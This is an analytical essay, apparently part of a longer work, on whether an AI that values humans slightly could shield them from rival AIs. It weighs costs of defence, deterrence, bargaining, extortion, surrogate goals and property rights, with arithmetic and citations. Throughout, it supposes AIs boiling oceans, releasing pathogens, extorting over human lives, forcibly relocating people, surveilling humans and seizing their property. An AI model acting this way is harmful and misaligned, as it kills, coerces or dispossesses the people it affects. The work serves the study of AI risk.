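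Attacking with an engineered disease would take very little matter or energy. A rival could deliver a pathogen in a capsule the size of a pebble, which could be hard to spot among the thousands of tonnes of cosmic dust that fall on Earth every year. It could also persuade or pay someone on Earth to make the pathogen. The defender would have to inspect what enters the atmosphere, control every laboratory and machine that can build organisms, and detect and treat new infections before they spread. Controlling territory in space would help only with the capsules. Most of the work would take place among humans, who might object to such close surveillance.

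### Moving people instead of defending Earth

An AI that cares about humans but has few resources might find it easier to move people than to defend the planet. Lifting 8 billion people averaging 80 kilograms out of Earth's gravity would take 4 × 10¹⁹ joules, which humanity uses in under six weeks. Real launches would waste a lot of energy, and the habitats would weigh far more than the people, but this would still be a small project for an AI with a noticeable share of a star's power.

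Wiblin suggests placing backups of civilisation in random orbits around the solar system, which he thinks humanity could almost certainly do within 1,000 years. That would help against an attacker in another galaxy, but much less against one nearby. In the last row of the table, a habitat can move only 100 kilometres before the beam arrives. Dodging would be useless, because a rival with a thousandth of the Sun's output could fill that whole area with light 9 billion times as strong as sunlight on Earth.

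Against a habitat a light-year away, the same rival would have to spread its beam over a circle 6 million kilometres in radius. The habitat would receive only a little more than twice the sunlight Earth gets, which it could survive with good cooling. Habitats that far out could run on fusion, and Wiblin says each could carry enough fuel for billions of years. But at 1 percent of light speed the journey would take a century, and the people on board would be easy to hit during the first part.

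People who stayed closer could live deep inside asteroids or moons. Rock would stop much of what would kill people on Earth's surface, and sealed habitats would make it harder for a disease to spread between them. Uploads would be even easier to protect, because the AI could hide their copies in cold, distant places. The hidden copies wouldn't be running, though, since computers give off heat that a rival could detect.

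Whether dispersal counts as protection depends on what the AI cares about. Suppose a rival has a 10 percent chance of destroying Earth. If the AI instead divides humanity equally among a million habitats, each with an independent 10 percent chance of destruction, extinction becomes practically impossible, but the expected number of deaths is still 800 million. Dispersal by itself would satisfy an AI that wanted the species to continue, but an AI that cared about each person would also have to make the habitats safer than Earth. The risks also might not be independent, because a rival that found a way into one habitat could try it on all the others.

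Moving also destroys much of what people would want the AI to protect. They couldn't take the oceans, the forests or their home towns into an asteroid, and most other species would stay behind. A commenter on the forum post *on eating the sun* expects that many people, probably the vast majority, would want to keep living on Earth in their physical bodies, and that many would want to have children. Uploading would be an even greater sacrifice, since people who reject it may regard it as dying.

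If the AI asked for consent, some people would refuse to leave. Shielding Earth from beams and asteroids takes nearly the same resources however many people live there. If 1 percent of humanity stayed, defending those 80 million people would require about a hundred times as much per person as defending all 8 billion. An AI that cared only slightly about humans might move the people who stayed by force or leave them undefended against the rival AI.

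## Threatening rivals and paying them

An AI that cares about humans but lacks the resources to shield Earth might still keep rivals away by threatening to retaliate if they attack, or by paying them to leave the planet alone. Either could take far fewer resources than a fight.

### Why a threat looks free

*Deterrence by punishment* means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat has to be carried out only if it fails, whereas deterrence by denial uses up resources even if nobody attacks, because the defences have to exist first. Suppose a caring AI has weapons that could wreck much of a rival's industry, and announces that it will use them if anyone harms humans. A rival that believed this would give up Earth's sunlight to protect everything else it owned, and the caring AI would never have to use the weapons.

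The rival has good reason not to believe it. Retaliation can't bring back the dead, and it uses resources the caring AI could spend on something else. If retaliating costs c and has a chance s of saving people who would otherwise die, an AI that weighs only those two things retaliates when

sV_g ≥ c.

With a V_g of a billionth and an even chance of saving everyone, the AI would spend up to half a billionth of its resources. To outweigh what an equally rich rival gains from Earth's sunlight, each unit it spent would have to destroy about 0.9 units of the rival's property. That may be feasible, since solar collectors are fragile. But an attack that boiled the oceans could be over within hours. If nobody were left to save, s would be zero and the AI would spend nothing. The risk of a wider war would also deter it.

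Strategists call the use of threats to protect another state *extended deterrence*. Such threats are harder to believe than threats made in self-defense, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Its chapter "The Art of Commitment" opens by observing that nobody doubts federal troops would defend California, whereas some Frenchmen doubted that American troops would defend France. Schelling adds that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had stayed up all night checking that it was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland was a different kind of decision, and many territories, he writes, are "just not worth a war". America's allies had doubts even though the United States had far more at stake in France than an AI with a V_g of a billionth has in Earth.

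### Making retaliation believable

Reputation is one remedy, because a state that fails to carry out one threat may not be believed when it makes the next. Retaliation can therefore be worthwhile even if it saves no one. If the caring AI's reputation is worth R to it, it retaliates when sV_g + R ≥ c, and R could be much larger than V_g because the AI's own safety may depend on being believed. But rivals might treat Earth as a special case. An AI that always avenges attacks on its own factories has shown only that it will defend its own property. It can't build a record of avenging humanity's extinction, because humanity can go extinct only once. It could punish small encroachments, such as a collector that slightly shades Earth, though an AI with a tiny budget could not do so often.

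The AI could also remove its ability to back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, suggests that such AIs might make credible commitments by deploying subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. A caring AI might build a weapon that fires automatically if humans die, and let its rivals inspect it.

This makes the threat believable but makes mistakes damaging. Suppose the caring AI would lose one percent of its resources by firing the weapon, including the damage it suffers in return. With a V_g of a billionth, the AI would build the weapon only if the total chance of firing it, whether through a false alarm or a rival's misjudgement, were below one in ten million. If that chance were one in a million, the expected loss would be ten times what human survival is worth to the AI.

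Smaller punishments would leave more room for error. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, revives Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish "price lists" for acts of war. Each human city, for example, might correspond to a particular cluster of an AI's computers. Earth's sunlight is only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so losing a billionth of its resources would be enough punishment for a rival with the whole output. A caring AI that could inflict this punishment at a similar loss to itself could bear that loss even if the threat sometimes failed.

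Rivals can make commitments too. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Both may discover too late that their demands are incompatible. Similarly, a rival might commit itself to taking Earth whatever the punishment, just as the caring AI commits itself to punishing whoever takes it.

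During the Cold War, the United States stationed soldiers in Europe to make its promises to defend it believable. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) describes a tripwire force as one too small to shift the local balance of forces. Politicians can find excuses to break a treaty, as France did when it abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938, but the argument was that they would find it much harder to ignore the deaths of their own soldiers. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* claim that such deaths would compel the United States to fight "even if it cared little for Europe itself". If that is right, tripwires might help an AI that cares little for humans make a believable promise to defend them.

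The caring AI could place some of its own computers or factories on Earth, so that an attack on humans would also be an attack on its property. But retaliating would not restore a destroyed factory any more than it would revive dead people, and an AI might not feel the anger that was supposed to make Americans fight. The AI would have a stronger reason to respond if it kept something on Earth that it needed to recover, or whose loss left it open to further attack.

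*The Truth About Tripwires* argues that small tripwire deployments do not deter aggression in practice. A University of Chicago dissertation by Slack finds that tripwires do deter conventional war when the protector can send more troops, but that determined attackers switch to methods that don't trigger them. A rival AI would have several of these methods, including shading Earth a little more each year or releasing a pathogen that killed every human but left the caring AI's machines running.

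### Paying a rival to stay away

Paying a rival may be better than threatening it, because war wastes resources that the two sides could share. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) called it the central puzzle about war that two sides fight even though both know in advance that a settlement would leave them better off.

Goldstein applies this bargaining model to a war between AIs and humanity. In one of his examples, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning, and war destroys 20 percent of the resources in dispute. Each side can therefore expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent from fighting, and both gain from any split that gives each more than 40 percent. Goldstein limits the model to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. The model therefore fits a conflict between two well-matched AIs better than one between humans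 and a far more powerful AI.

Suppose the caring AI would keep Earth in a war with probability p, and the war would cost it c_g and the rival c_r. On average, the rival gains (1 − p)V_r − c_r from fighting, so it will accept anything above that to stay away. The caring AI gains pV_g − c_g from fighting, or V_g minus the price from a deal. Both prefer a deal at any price between

(1 − p)V_r − c_r and (1 − p)V_g + c_g.

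In the earlier contest with V_g = 10⁻⁹, k = 1 and a rival that wants only Earth's sunlight, p is 0.69, c_g is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and c_r is about 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, before counting sustenance. The rival would accept anything above 0.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the caring AI would pay up to 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If they split the difference, the caring AI pays 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is slightly more than it would spend on the war, but humans are certain to survive if the rival keeps its word. If the caring AI could make a single final offer, it could secure their safety by paying about a fifth of what it would spend on fighting.

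The table shows how the range changes in three other cases. V_g is a billionth throughout.

| Case | Humans' chance in a war | Least the rival would accept | Most the caring AI would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, k = 1 | 69% | 0.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The same, after the caring AI pays for sustenance | 55% | 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Earth's sunlight, k = 0.1 | 18% | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
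| Earth's sunlight, k = 1, each AI a thousandth as rich | 0.2% | 4,480 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

In the last row, no payment would satisfy both AIs, because the rival wants nearly 450 times as much as the caring AI would give. They can still avoid a war if the rival pays the caring AI to step aside. The caring AI expects so little from fighting that it would accept a payment equal to about five millionths of a billionth of its own resources, which the rival would gladly give. More generally, if Earth is worth more to the rival than human survival is to the caring AI, their combined gain is largest when the rival gets the planet. A bargain that keeps peace between the AIs may then still result in humans' deaths.

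The range also assumes that both sides would fight if they failed to agree. If a war would cost the caring AI more than pV_g, it would abandon Earth instead of fighting, and would pay at most V_g to keep it. If a war would cost the rival more than (1 − p)V_r, the rival would stay away without payment.

Compensating a rival with sunlight should be easy, since a rival that wants energy has no reason to care where it comes from. The caring AI could use collectors elsewhere to send it as much power as Earth receives. Fearon considers whether some disputes might have no peaceful solution because the sides can't divide what they both want, but he finds this less convincing than other explanations for war, partly because one side can usually compensate the other with something else. Powell (2006) goes further and treats such disputes as cases in which the sides can't trust each other to keep a bargain.

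### Why the AIs might fight anyway

Fearon's first main explanation for war is private information. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and willingness to fight, and may gain by lying about them. A rival that would accept 0.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ might claim to need ten times as much. If the caring AI assumes every such claim is a bluff, it will sometimes refuse a rival whose claim is true.

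Disagreement about who would win can remove the range. If both sides in Goldstein's example thought they had a 65 percent chance of winning, each would expect 52 percent from fighting, and no split could give both that much. Goldstein thinks AIs and humans are especially likely to disagree because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two have never fought before, and they may analyse the same evidence differently. The first two reasons also apply to a war between AIs. The third may be weaker if the AIs reason alike or can inspect each other's code. Fearon also notes that the result can change when a side expects many similar dealings, because it then has a reputation worth protecting.

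His other main explanation is that one side may have reason to break the agreement later. Suppose a rival accepts a small payment and then develops weapons that reduce k from 1 to 0.1. The least it would accept rises about sevenfold, to 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ (third row of the table), so it would have reason to ask for more. Taking Earth could never gain the rival more than V_r, however strong it became, so an AI with a V_g above V_r could in principle keep paying. But a rival that strong might be able to take both the payment and the planet. Paying in instalments that stop if anyone attacks Earth gives the rival a reason to keep its promise, but only while the caring AI can still refuse to pay.

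An AI that expects a rival to overtake it may prefer to attack first. Goldstein reports a later argument by Fearon that rational sides can often bargain through a gradual shift in power, which makes sudden shifts more dangerous. Goldstein expects AI to cause sudden shifts, through unexpected new abilities or AIs that improve themselves. An AI with a V_g of a billionth is very unlikely to start such a war for humans' sake, but it might start one for its own sake, and people on Earth could die in it.

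Some bargains change the balance of power between the parties. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights in the 1967 war, where holding the high ground would give either side a decisive advantage. The orbits closest to the Sun might be similarly valuable, because an AI there can shade its competitors' collectors. A caring AI that gave up those orbits in exchange for peace would find it harder to enforce the agreement.

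### Extortion

A rival with no use for Earth may still threaten humans if it knows that another AI values them. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes this danger for an AI that controls important resources and has learned what humans want. Other AIs might try to extort it by threatening to do whatever most effectively violates human preferences, such as killing people.

If the caring AI is sure the rival will carry out the threat, it would pay up to V_g to prevent it, no matter how useful Earth is to the rival. An AI with a V_g of a thousandth would pay up to a million times as much as an equally rich AI with a V_g of a billionth, and an AI that cares nothing for humans would pay nothing. A single threat also works against every AI that cares about humans, so if ten of them each have a V_g of a billionth, the rival could try to collect from all ten.

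Greater care made humans safer in the contest over Earth's sunlight, but it need not do so under extortion. Suppose the rival must first win the ability to kill humans, and would then demand half of V_g, which the caring AI would hand over. The rival would gain exactly what the caring AI would lose, so their stakes are equal. When k is 1, the contest formula then gives the caring AI a 50 percent chance of keeping control, whether its V_g is a billionth or a tenth. It spends an eighth of V_g on the contest, so an AI that cares more spends more without making humans any safer.

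The extortionist has the same credibility problem as an AI that threatens to retaliate. It would gain nothing by killing people after the caring AI has refused to pay, so it needs a reputation for carrying out its threats or a binding commitment. But carrying out this threat with a pathogen may take far fewer resources than fighting a war between AIs.

Baumann considers it quite difficult to reliably distinguish threats from trade, and possibly a critical problem in preventing the worst outcomes. A rival that wants Earth's sunlight would take it even if nobody cared about humans, so paying it to stay away is a kind of trade. An extortionist, which would have left Earth alone if nobody had cared, has a reason to pretend that it wants the planet. An AI that pays every rival with a plausible claim will therefore attract false claims.

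### Refusing to pay

If rivals were certain that the caring AI would never give in, they would have no reason to threaten humans. Such a refusal can be credible. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, point to experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a split of some money and both get nothing if the other rejects it. People often agree on an equal split, although in theory the second person should accept almost any amount. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that feelings about fairness and revenge may commit people to rejecting bad offers.

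An AI that cares only slightly about humans could convincingly refuse to give in to threats against them, because it has little to lose. This is alarming for humans because if a rival doubts the refusal, or has already bound itself to carry out its threat, they die and the AI loses only a billionth of what it values. Baumann warns that a policy of refusing also makes threateners worse off, which may give them a reason to punish it. They would aim that punishment at what the AI really cares about, which in this case is people.

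### Making failed threats harmless

Oesterheld and Conitzer propose a way to make conflict less harmful without deciding who should give in. Their proposal, a *safe Pareto improvement*, is a change to how the parties bargain that is certain to leave none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained.

In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both demand it and send armies, a devastating war follows. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but treat a clash of demands as though it were that war. Since the representatives face the same choices with the same payoffs, they should make the same decisions as before, but the countries would have a harmless disagreement whenever they would have gone to war. Each country gives this instruction only if the other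 does too, because otherwise one could send its army against an undefended opponent.

A *surrogate goal* is meant to redirect an extortionist's threats toward something harmless. In Baumann's example, an agent makes itself care strongly about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill someone. If the agent refuses to pay and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a harmless sphere. A caring AI could adopt such a goal to divert rivals' threats away from humans.

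Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, ran the first experiments on surrogate goals with language models. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens either to harm the agent's owner or to burn an equal amount of the threatener's own money. They tried to make the agent equally likely to give in to either threat. Instructing the model worked poorly. Further training worked much better, and so did a procedure that detects a threat to burn money, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and asks the model to respond without mentioning surrogate goals. This procedure changed behaviour in scenarios without threats by no more than about 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 percent for the trained models. These results show that developers can give a model roughly the right responses, but not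 that an extortionist would switch to threatening the surrogate goal.

The extortionist has to believe that the caring AI values the surrogate goal. Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers judge an agent's values partly by its actions, but an ideal surrogate goal doesn't affect those actions unless somebody threatens it. Making AIs' goals transparent could solve this. Carrying out the surrogate threat also has to take about as few of the extortionist's resources as killing people, which is hard to achieve if a small capsule of pathogens would be enough to kill them. If the extortionist knows better than the caring AI how many resources it would need, the caring AI may have to make the surrogate threat more attractive, and would then lose more resources to extortion.

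Even a perfect surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, since the AI still pays whenever it would have paid before. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that agents may also demand more if they expect conflict to be harmless, so others may refuse to take part without proof that this won't happen. The parties might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements and then have to bargain over which to use. The group expects that advanced AIs will probably use these methods anyway, but worries that early AIs or their developers could rule them out with hasty commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies how far the methods help agents that have beliefs about how the others will behave. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, it identifies conditions under which each agent would choose to take part,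 but it is still unclear how well those conditions would hold in practice.

None of this protects humans from a rival that wants Earth itself, because a platinum sphere doesn't replace the sunlight. A safe Pareto improvement also guarantees only that its parties are no worse off, and humans might not be among them. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AIs could simulate a war and honour the result. Both AIs would avoid the losses of a real war, but if the caring AI had a 69 percent chance of winning, humans would still have a 31 percent chance of losing Earth.

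An agreement to disarm would protect humans more directly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can check by watching what happens, including promises not to take certain actions. Two AIs might agree not to aim large groups of mirrors at Earth, and each could watch the other's mirrors. But a beam gives no warning, so the caring AI might notice a breach only as the oceans began to boil. A secret laboratory making pathogens would be even harder to monitor.

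## Protection that the caring AI already pays for

A caring AI would own factories, computers and solar collectors that rivals might want, so it would need sensors, guards and weapons even if there were no humans. This is the best reason to think that protecting humans could take few resources. It would require only the extra resources needed to include them in a defence the AI is building anyway, which might be almost none.

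### Marginal and average cost

Suppose an AI spends 20 percent of its resources on defending a million sites of its own. The *average cost* is the total divided by the number of sites, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ of its resources per site. If the AI's patrols and sensors already cover the region around Earth, adding Earth to the list might raise the total by only 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources, which is the *marginal cost* of protecting humans. For an AI with a V_g of a billionth, the average cost is 200 times too high, but the marginal cost is only a tenth of the most it would spend.

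The marginal cost is the one to compare with V_g, because it is all the AI would save by abandoning humans. The condition for human survival becomes

V_g ≥ sustenance cost + (cost of defending itself and humans − cost of defending itself alone).

The difference in brackets can also be larger than the average. A police force can easily protect one more house on a street it already patrols, but a house on an island might need its own boat and crew.

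### Several police for every human

Carl Shulman, who has written with the philosopher Nick Bostrom about sharing the world with digital minds, made a similar argument in the comments on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares had written that taking humans apart sounded much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them from ever building a competing superintelligence. Shulman replied that an AI society could give every human several superintelligent police, who could watch people continuously, restrain any dangerous action, control all computing equipment, and help run the place where humans lived. He thought this would take little compared with the energy in people's food, let alone a trillionth of the AIs' resources. The society would already have "impregnable" machines everywhere else and would only need to make more of them.

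The arithmetic supports his claim. If every person had ten guards, and each guard used as much power as a human body, the guards would use 8 × 10¹² watts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. An AI that controlled the Sun and had a V_g of a billionth could power them nearly 50,000 times over.

But Shulman was discussing the resources needed to contain humans. Humans are much weaker than his police, so the number of police needed depends on the number of humans, whereas the number needed against a rival AI depends on the size of its attack. A rival that attacked with as much power as Earth receives in sunlight would be using more than 20,000 times as much power as all of those police.

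Part of Shulman's argument extends to defence against equals. An AI that has already invented good sensors and interceptors for itself doesn't have to invent them again for humans. Extra copies of verified software take almost no resources, so humans could share the AI's protection against hacking. But the AI has to build every interceptor it fires, and one guarding a factory near Mercury can't also guard Earth.

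Another commenter in the thread doubted that even containment would take so few resources. An army of a billion soldiers would barely notice a hundred enemies, but the commenter was less sure that a smaller AI would be a mere nuisance to one with a trillion times its computing power. If humans lived under guard for 10³⁶ years, the commenter thought, some genius might work out how to build an AI in their head and find somewhere the guards weren't looking. Even if the smaller AI couldn't win, the commenter thought dealing with the threat might take many orders of magnitude more resources than killing all the humans.

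An indifferent AI would decide by that comparison alone and choose the option that took fewer resources. A caring AI would compare the resources needed to guard against the threat with its V_g. Suppose its V_g is a billionth and killing everyone would take 10⁻¹⁵ of its resources. If guarding against the threat took a thousand times as much as killing everyone, it would take a thousandth of V_g. If it took a billion times as much, it would take a thousand times V_g. Nobody in the thread could say which was more likely, and it is at least as hard to estimate the resources needed against a rival that is already as strong as the defender.

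### When the extra cost would be small

The marginal cost of protection is likely to be small if humans live inside the area the AI already defends, are vulnerable to the same attacks as its machines, and don't attract further attacks.

Whether Earth falls inside the defended area depends on where the AI keeps its property. Early on, most of its factories would probably be on Earth, so it would have to defend the planet for its own sake. If it later moved its industry to a swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, Earth would be outside the defended area. Suppose the AI spent 1 percent of its resources on guarding the edge of that swarm, and the resources needed rose in proportion to the area guarded. Extending the defended sphere as far as Earth would make its surface 6.7 times larger and take another 5.7 percent of the AI's resources. A separate sphere around Earth, as wide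 as the Moon's orbit, would take only about 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ of them, but that is still 440 times a V_g of one billionth. Moving people into the swarm would make this extra defence unnecessary, but they would have to give up living on Earth.

Some AIs might not have a defended area at all. An AI with copies of itself in thousands of places could survive losing some of them. It might defend each site only well enough to have a 99 percent chance of stopping an attack, because it could rebuild whatever it lost. That standard would be too low for a site where everyone lived. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping a missile, as in the earlier example, 99 percent safety takes two interceptors per missile and 99.99 percent takes four.

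Humans are also vulnerable to things that machines hardly notice.

| Attack | Effect on the AI's machines | Effect on humans | Would the AI's own defences help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Could disable or capture them | Could turn the machines around them against them | Yes |
| Missiles and asteroids | Destroy them | Kill them | Yes, if humans live nearby |
| A few degrees of warming | Little | Crops fail and ecosystems collapse | No |
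| Shade between Earth and the Sun | None on collectors nearer the Sun | Cold and famine | No |
| Loss of air | Little, if they were built for space | Death within minutes | No |
| Engineered disease | None | Could kill everyone | No |

A rival would choose an attack that the caring AI's own defences didn't cover. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), Salib and Goldstein describe weapons that would devastate humans while leaving the world's resources untouched, and they consider such weapons a sign of an extremely powerful AI. An engineered disease would fit that description. The caring AI would have no need to guard itself against disease, so the whole cost of research, air filters, tests and treatments would be a marginal cost of protecting humans.

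Guards like Shulman's could do some of the work of biological defence, since they would already be watching everyone and could test the air and treat the sick. Whether the AI could supply the resources for the research depends on the size of its industry. A billionth of its power would supply fewer than twenty homes if its industry uses as much power as humanity does today, but would be tens of thousands of times humanity's present power use if it controls the Sun. A caring AI might therefore be able to support biological defence once its industry is very large, but people would have to survive until then.

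Rival AIs could attack humans to take Earth's sunlight or to extort the caring AI. A rival might also try to recruit humans who live inside the caring AI's defences. They could let the rival in or build an AI that sided with it, so the caring AI would also have to guard against the people it protects.

Even when a single defence covers everything, it may have to grow to include Earth. In the earlier model, a defender that builds its defences first has to spend the prize divided by k to keep a rival away. Let W be what the rival would gain by taking the caring AI's own property. If one victory would win both that property and Earth, the defender needs

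(W + V_r) ÷ k.

Without Earth, the defender would need W ÷ k, so Earth adds V_r ÷ k, the same amount as a separate defence. Sharing a defence saves nothing because the larger prize justifies a larger attack. But if the rival can attack only one place at a time and the defender can send all its forces there, the defender needs only enough to protect the most valuable target. Earth then adds nothing unless it is that target. Distances in the solar system make it difficult to concentrate forces this way, since those near Mercury might take weeks to reach Earth.

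### Protection through trade

A caring AI might not have to pay for humans' protection by itself. If the AIs respected one another's property under rules that also covered humans, even a rival that didn't care about people would have a reason to leave them alone. What the AIs spent on enforcing those rules among themselves would then protect humans too.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, whose work on war between AIs and humanity came up earlier, propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They begin with a game in which humans and AIs each decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. A peace treaty can't solve this, because no court would be left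 to enforce it after a successful attack.

Courts can, however, enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 points from a surprise attack, so both do better by staying at peace. Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience, saying that in general it would only increase the number of trades required. But with these numbers, if the value an AI placed on each successive trade fell by more than 0.06 percent, the total would never reach 5,000.

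The AIs also need a reason to keep trading with humans. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could stay useful even if AIs were better at everything. They compare this to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She would lose $500 of income by doing so, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its machines, because using its chips to control robots would take them away from more valuable work.

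Trade in labour protects humans only if they don't use up whatever the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A rival that wants Earth's sunlight is short of energy by definition, so trade is least likely to protect humans from the rival that threatens them most. Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade would not restrain an AI strong enough to attack with almost no loss to itself.

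In episode *44* (2025) of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Salib described the peaceful outcome in their first game as humans and AIs "ignoring each other". Humans might let the AIs collect resources elsewhere, and "give them Jupiter". That could work with one group of AIs, but with several, it would also depend on none of them returning to take Earth.

### Property rights for people who do no work

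In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would leave humans' property alone, even if humans did no useful work and lived entirely on income from what they owned, because the AIs would be afraid of undermining property rights in general. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't take everything in Alaska, which is worth roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could change the constitution and would easily win a war. Part of the reason is that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that everybody else would wonder whether they were next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so even those who kept theirs would find less to buy. As an example, he describes Russia after 1918,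 when the Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops. He says industrial output fell by about 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, though a world war and a civil war also contributed.

Secure property is what game theorists call a focal point, a rule that people follow because they expect everyone else to. Assadi argues that a focal point doesn't depend on affection, shared values or the balance of power. If he is right, protecting humans could require no care from AIs, and V_g could be zero.

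Assadi lists three other rules that AIs might settle on instead, all of which would exclude humans. They might recognize property only for a single dominant AI, only for AIs that are exceptionally good at coordinating, or only for AIs in general. The first rule would become likely if one AI improved itself so fast that it no longer needed anyone else. In his post, written around the start of 2026, Assadi put the chance of a rapid, self-sustaining improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. His argument depends heavily on that estimate, because he expects humans to be safe only if AIs spend a long time inside human institutions and acquire property there.

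He doubts that AIs would coordinate perfectly against humans, because they would also face the two problems Fearon uses to explain war, private information and unreliable promises. Neural networks are hard to inspect, and an AI built jointly to enforce a treaty might contain a back door. He also points out that very unequal parties often respect each other's property. For example, Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it doesn't seize his stock.

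Assadi's historical examples show some limits to this protection. Thomas Jefferson's government encouraged the Cherokee to adopt modern farming, so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. Andrew Jackson later abandoned the policy and removed them from their land. Assadi blames both racism and a lack of police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. The removal made other tribes less willing to trust American offers, as his theory predicts, but that didn't save the Cherokee. In Tasmania, British settlers took everything from a people who had far less technology and had never shared a property system with them. Assadi thinks a long period of shared institutions would prevent a similar outcome between AIs and humans.

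### Whether AIs could leave humans out

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to respect one another's property and still take everything humans own. They write in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It) that nobody who saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn would think he was a thief. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. That arrangement clearly wouldn't last, though nobody could predict when the humans would change the laws. AIs might also be able to read each other's minds, or redesign themselves to be easy to check, and then they wouldn't have to judge an AI's honesty by how it had treated humans.

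The disagreement is largely about whether AIs would see themselves in the humans' position. In episode 48 of *AXRP*, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested to Assadi that AIs could exclude anyone who did no useful work. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will also become obsolete. By then, he argued, they will own property, and a rule that allows robbing the useless would apply to them.

But the AIs taking the property would choose the rule. If the rule were that biological beings can't own anything, it would never apply to an AI, however obsolete that AI became. Assadi answers that "AIs against humans" is only one of many ways to divide the world, and that mixed alliances of humans and AIs are just as natural. He thinks AIs would be more likely to unite against humans if humans denied them rights. That is plausible while humans and AIs work in the same organisations, but less so when humans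 do no work, because an alliance would then gain little by including them.

Filan also pointed out that people don't spare pigs to set a good example for future AIs. Assadi answered that pigs don't follow any rule against killing, so there is nothing to reciprocate. He added that most people have never considered how AIs might one day judge them, whereas AIs would certainly know that stronger AIs were coming. The second answer is better because his theory depends on AIs fearing their successors, and what humans do in return should matter much less.

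A commenter on *give ais a stake in the future*, an essay on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, says that groups that kept political power after losing all their economic power seem rare or nonexistent, and mentions the European aristocracy. People who only own things need courts and police to protect their property, and they may lose influence over both once nobody needs their work.

### What would make exclusion costly

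Assadi's argument is stronger because Earth would be worth so little to a rich rival AI. Suppose taking Earth might set off a general collapse of property rights in which the rival would lose half of what it owned. If the rival already controls as much power as the Sun produces and wants only Earth's sunlight, taking Earth would add 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its current resources. A collapse risk of about one in a billion would then outweigh the gain.

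Humans who own a lot would be much less secure. If they owned a tenth of everything, and the AIs seized it and divided it in proportion to their wealth, each AI would become about 11 percent richer. The risk of collapse would have to be at least 20 percent to stop them. Under Assadi's proposal, humans would at first own nearly everything except the AIs, so the temptation would be greatest then. He expects AIs to acquire most property gradually through wages and investment, which would reduce what they could gain from a seizure.

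Robbing humans risks a collapse only if somebody reacts to it. In the podcast, Assadi suggested that weaker AIs might go on strike, or demand higher wages, after seeing stronger ones rob humans. Filan imagined the strongest AIs doing 60 percent of the work and weaker ones the rest, and suggested that the strongest might respond to a strike by killing the weaker AIs and running copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first. Exclusion is therefore most costly when AIs differ widely in ability, depend on one another's work, and can't easily replace each other with copies.

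Human property would also be safer if AIs could not separate it from their own. If humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies and had lent each other money, cancelling every human claim would damage AIs' finances too. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could build a system to cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover, though the threat would have to be credible.

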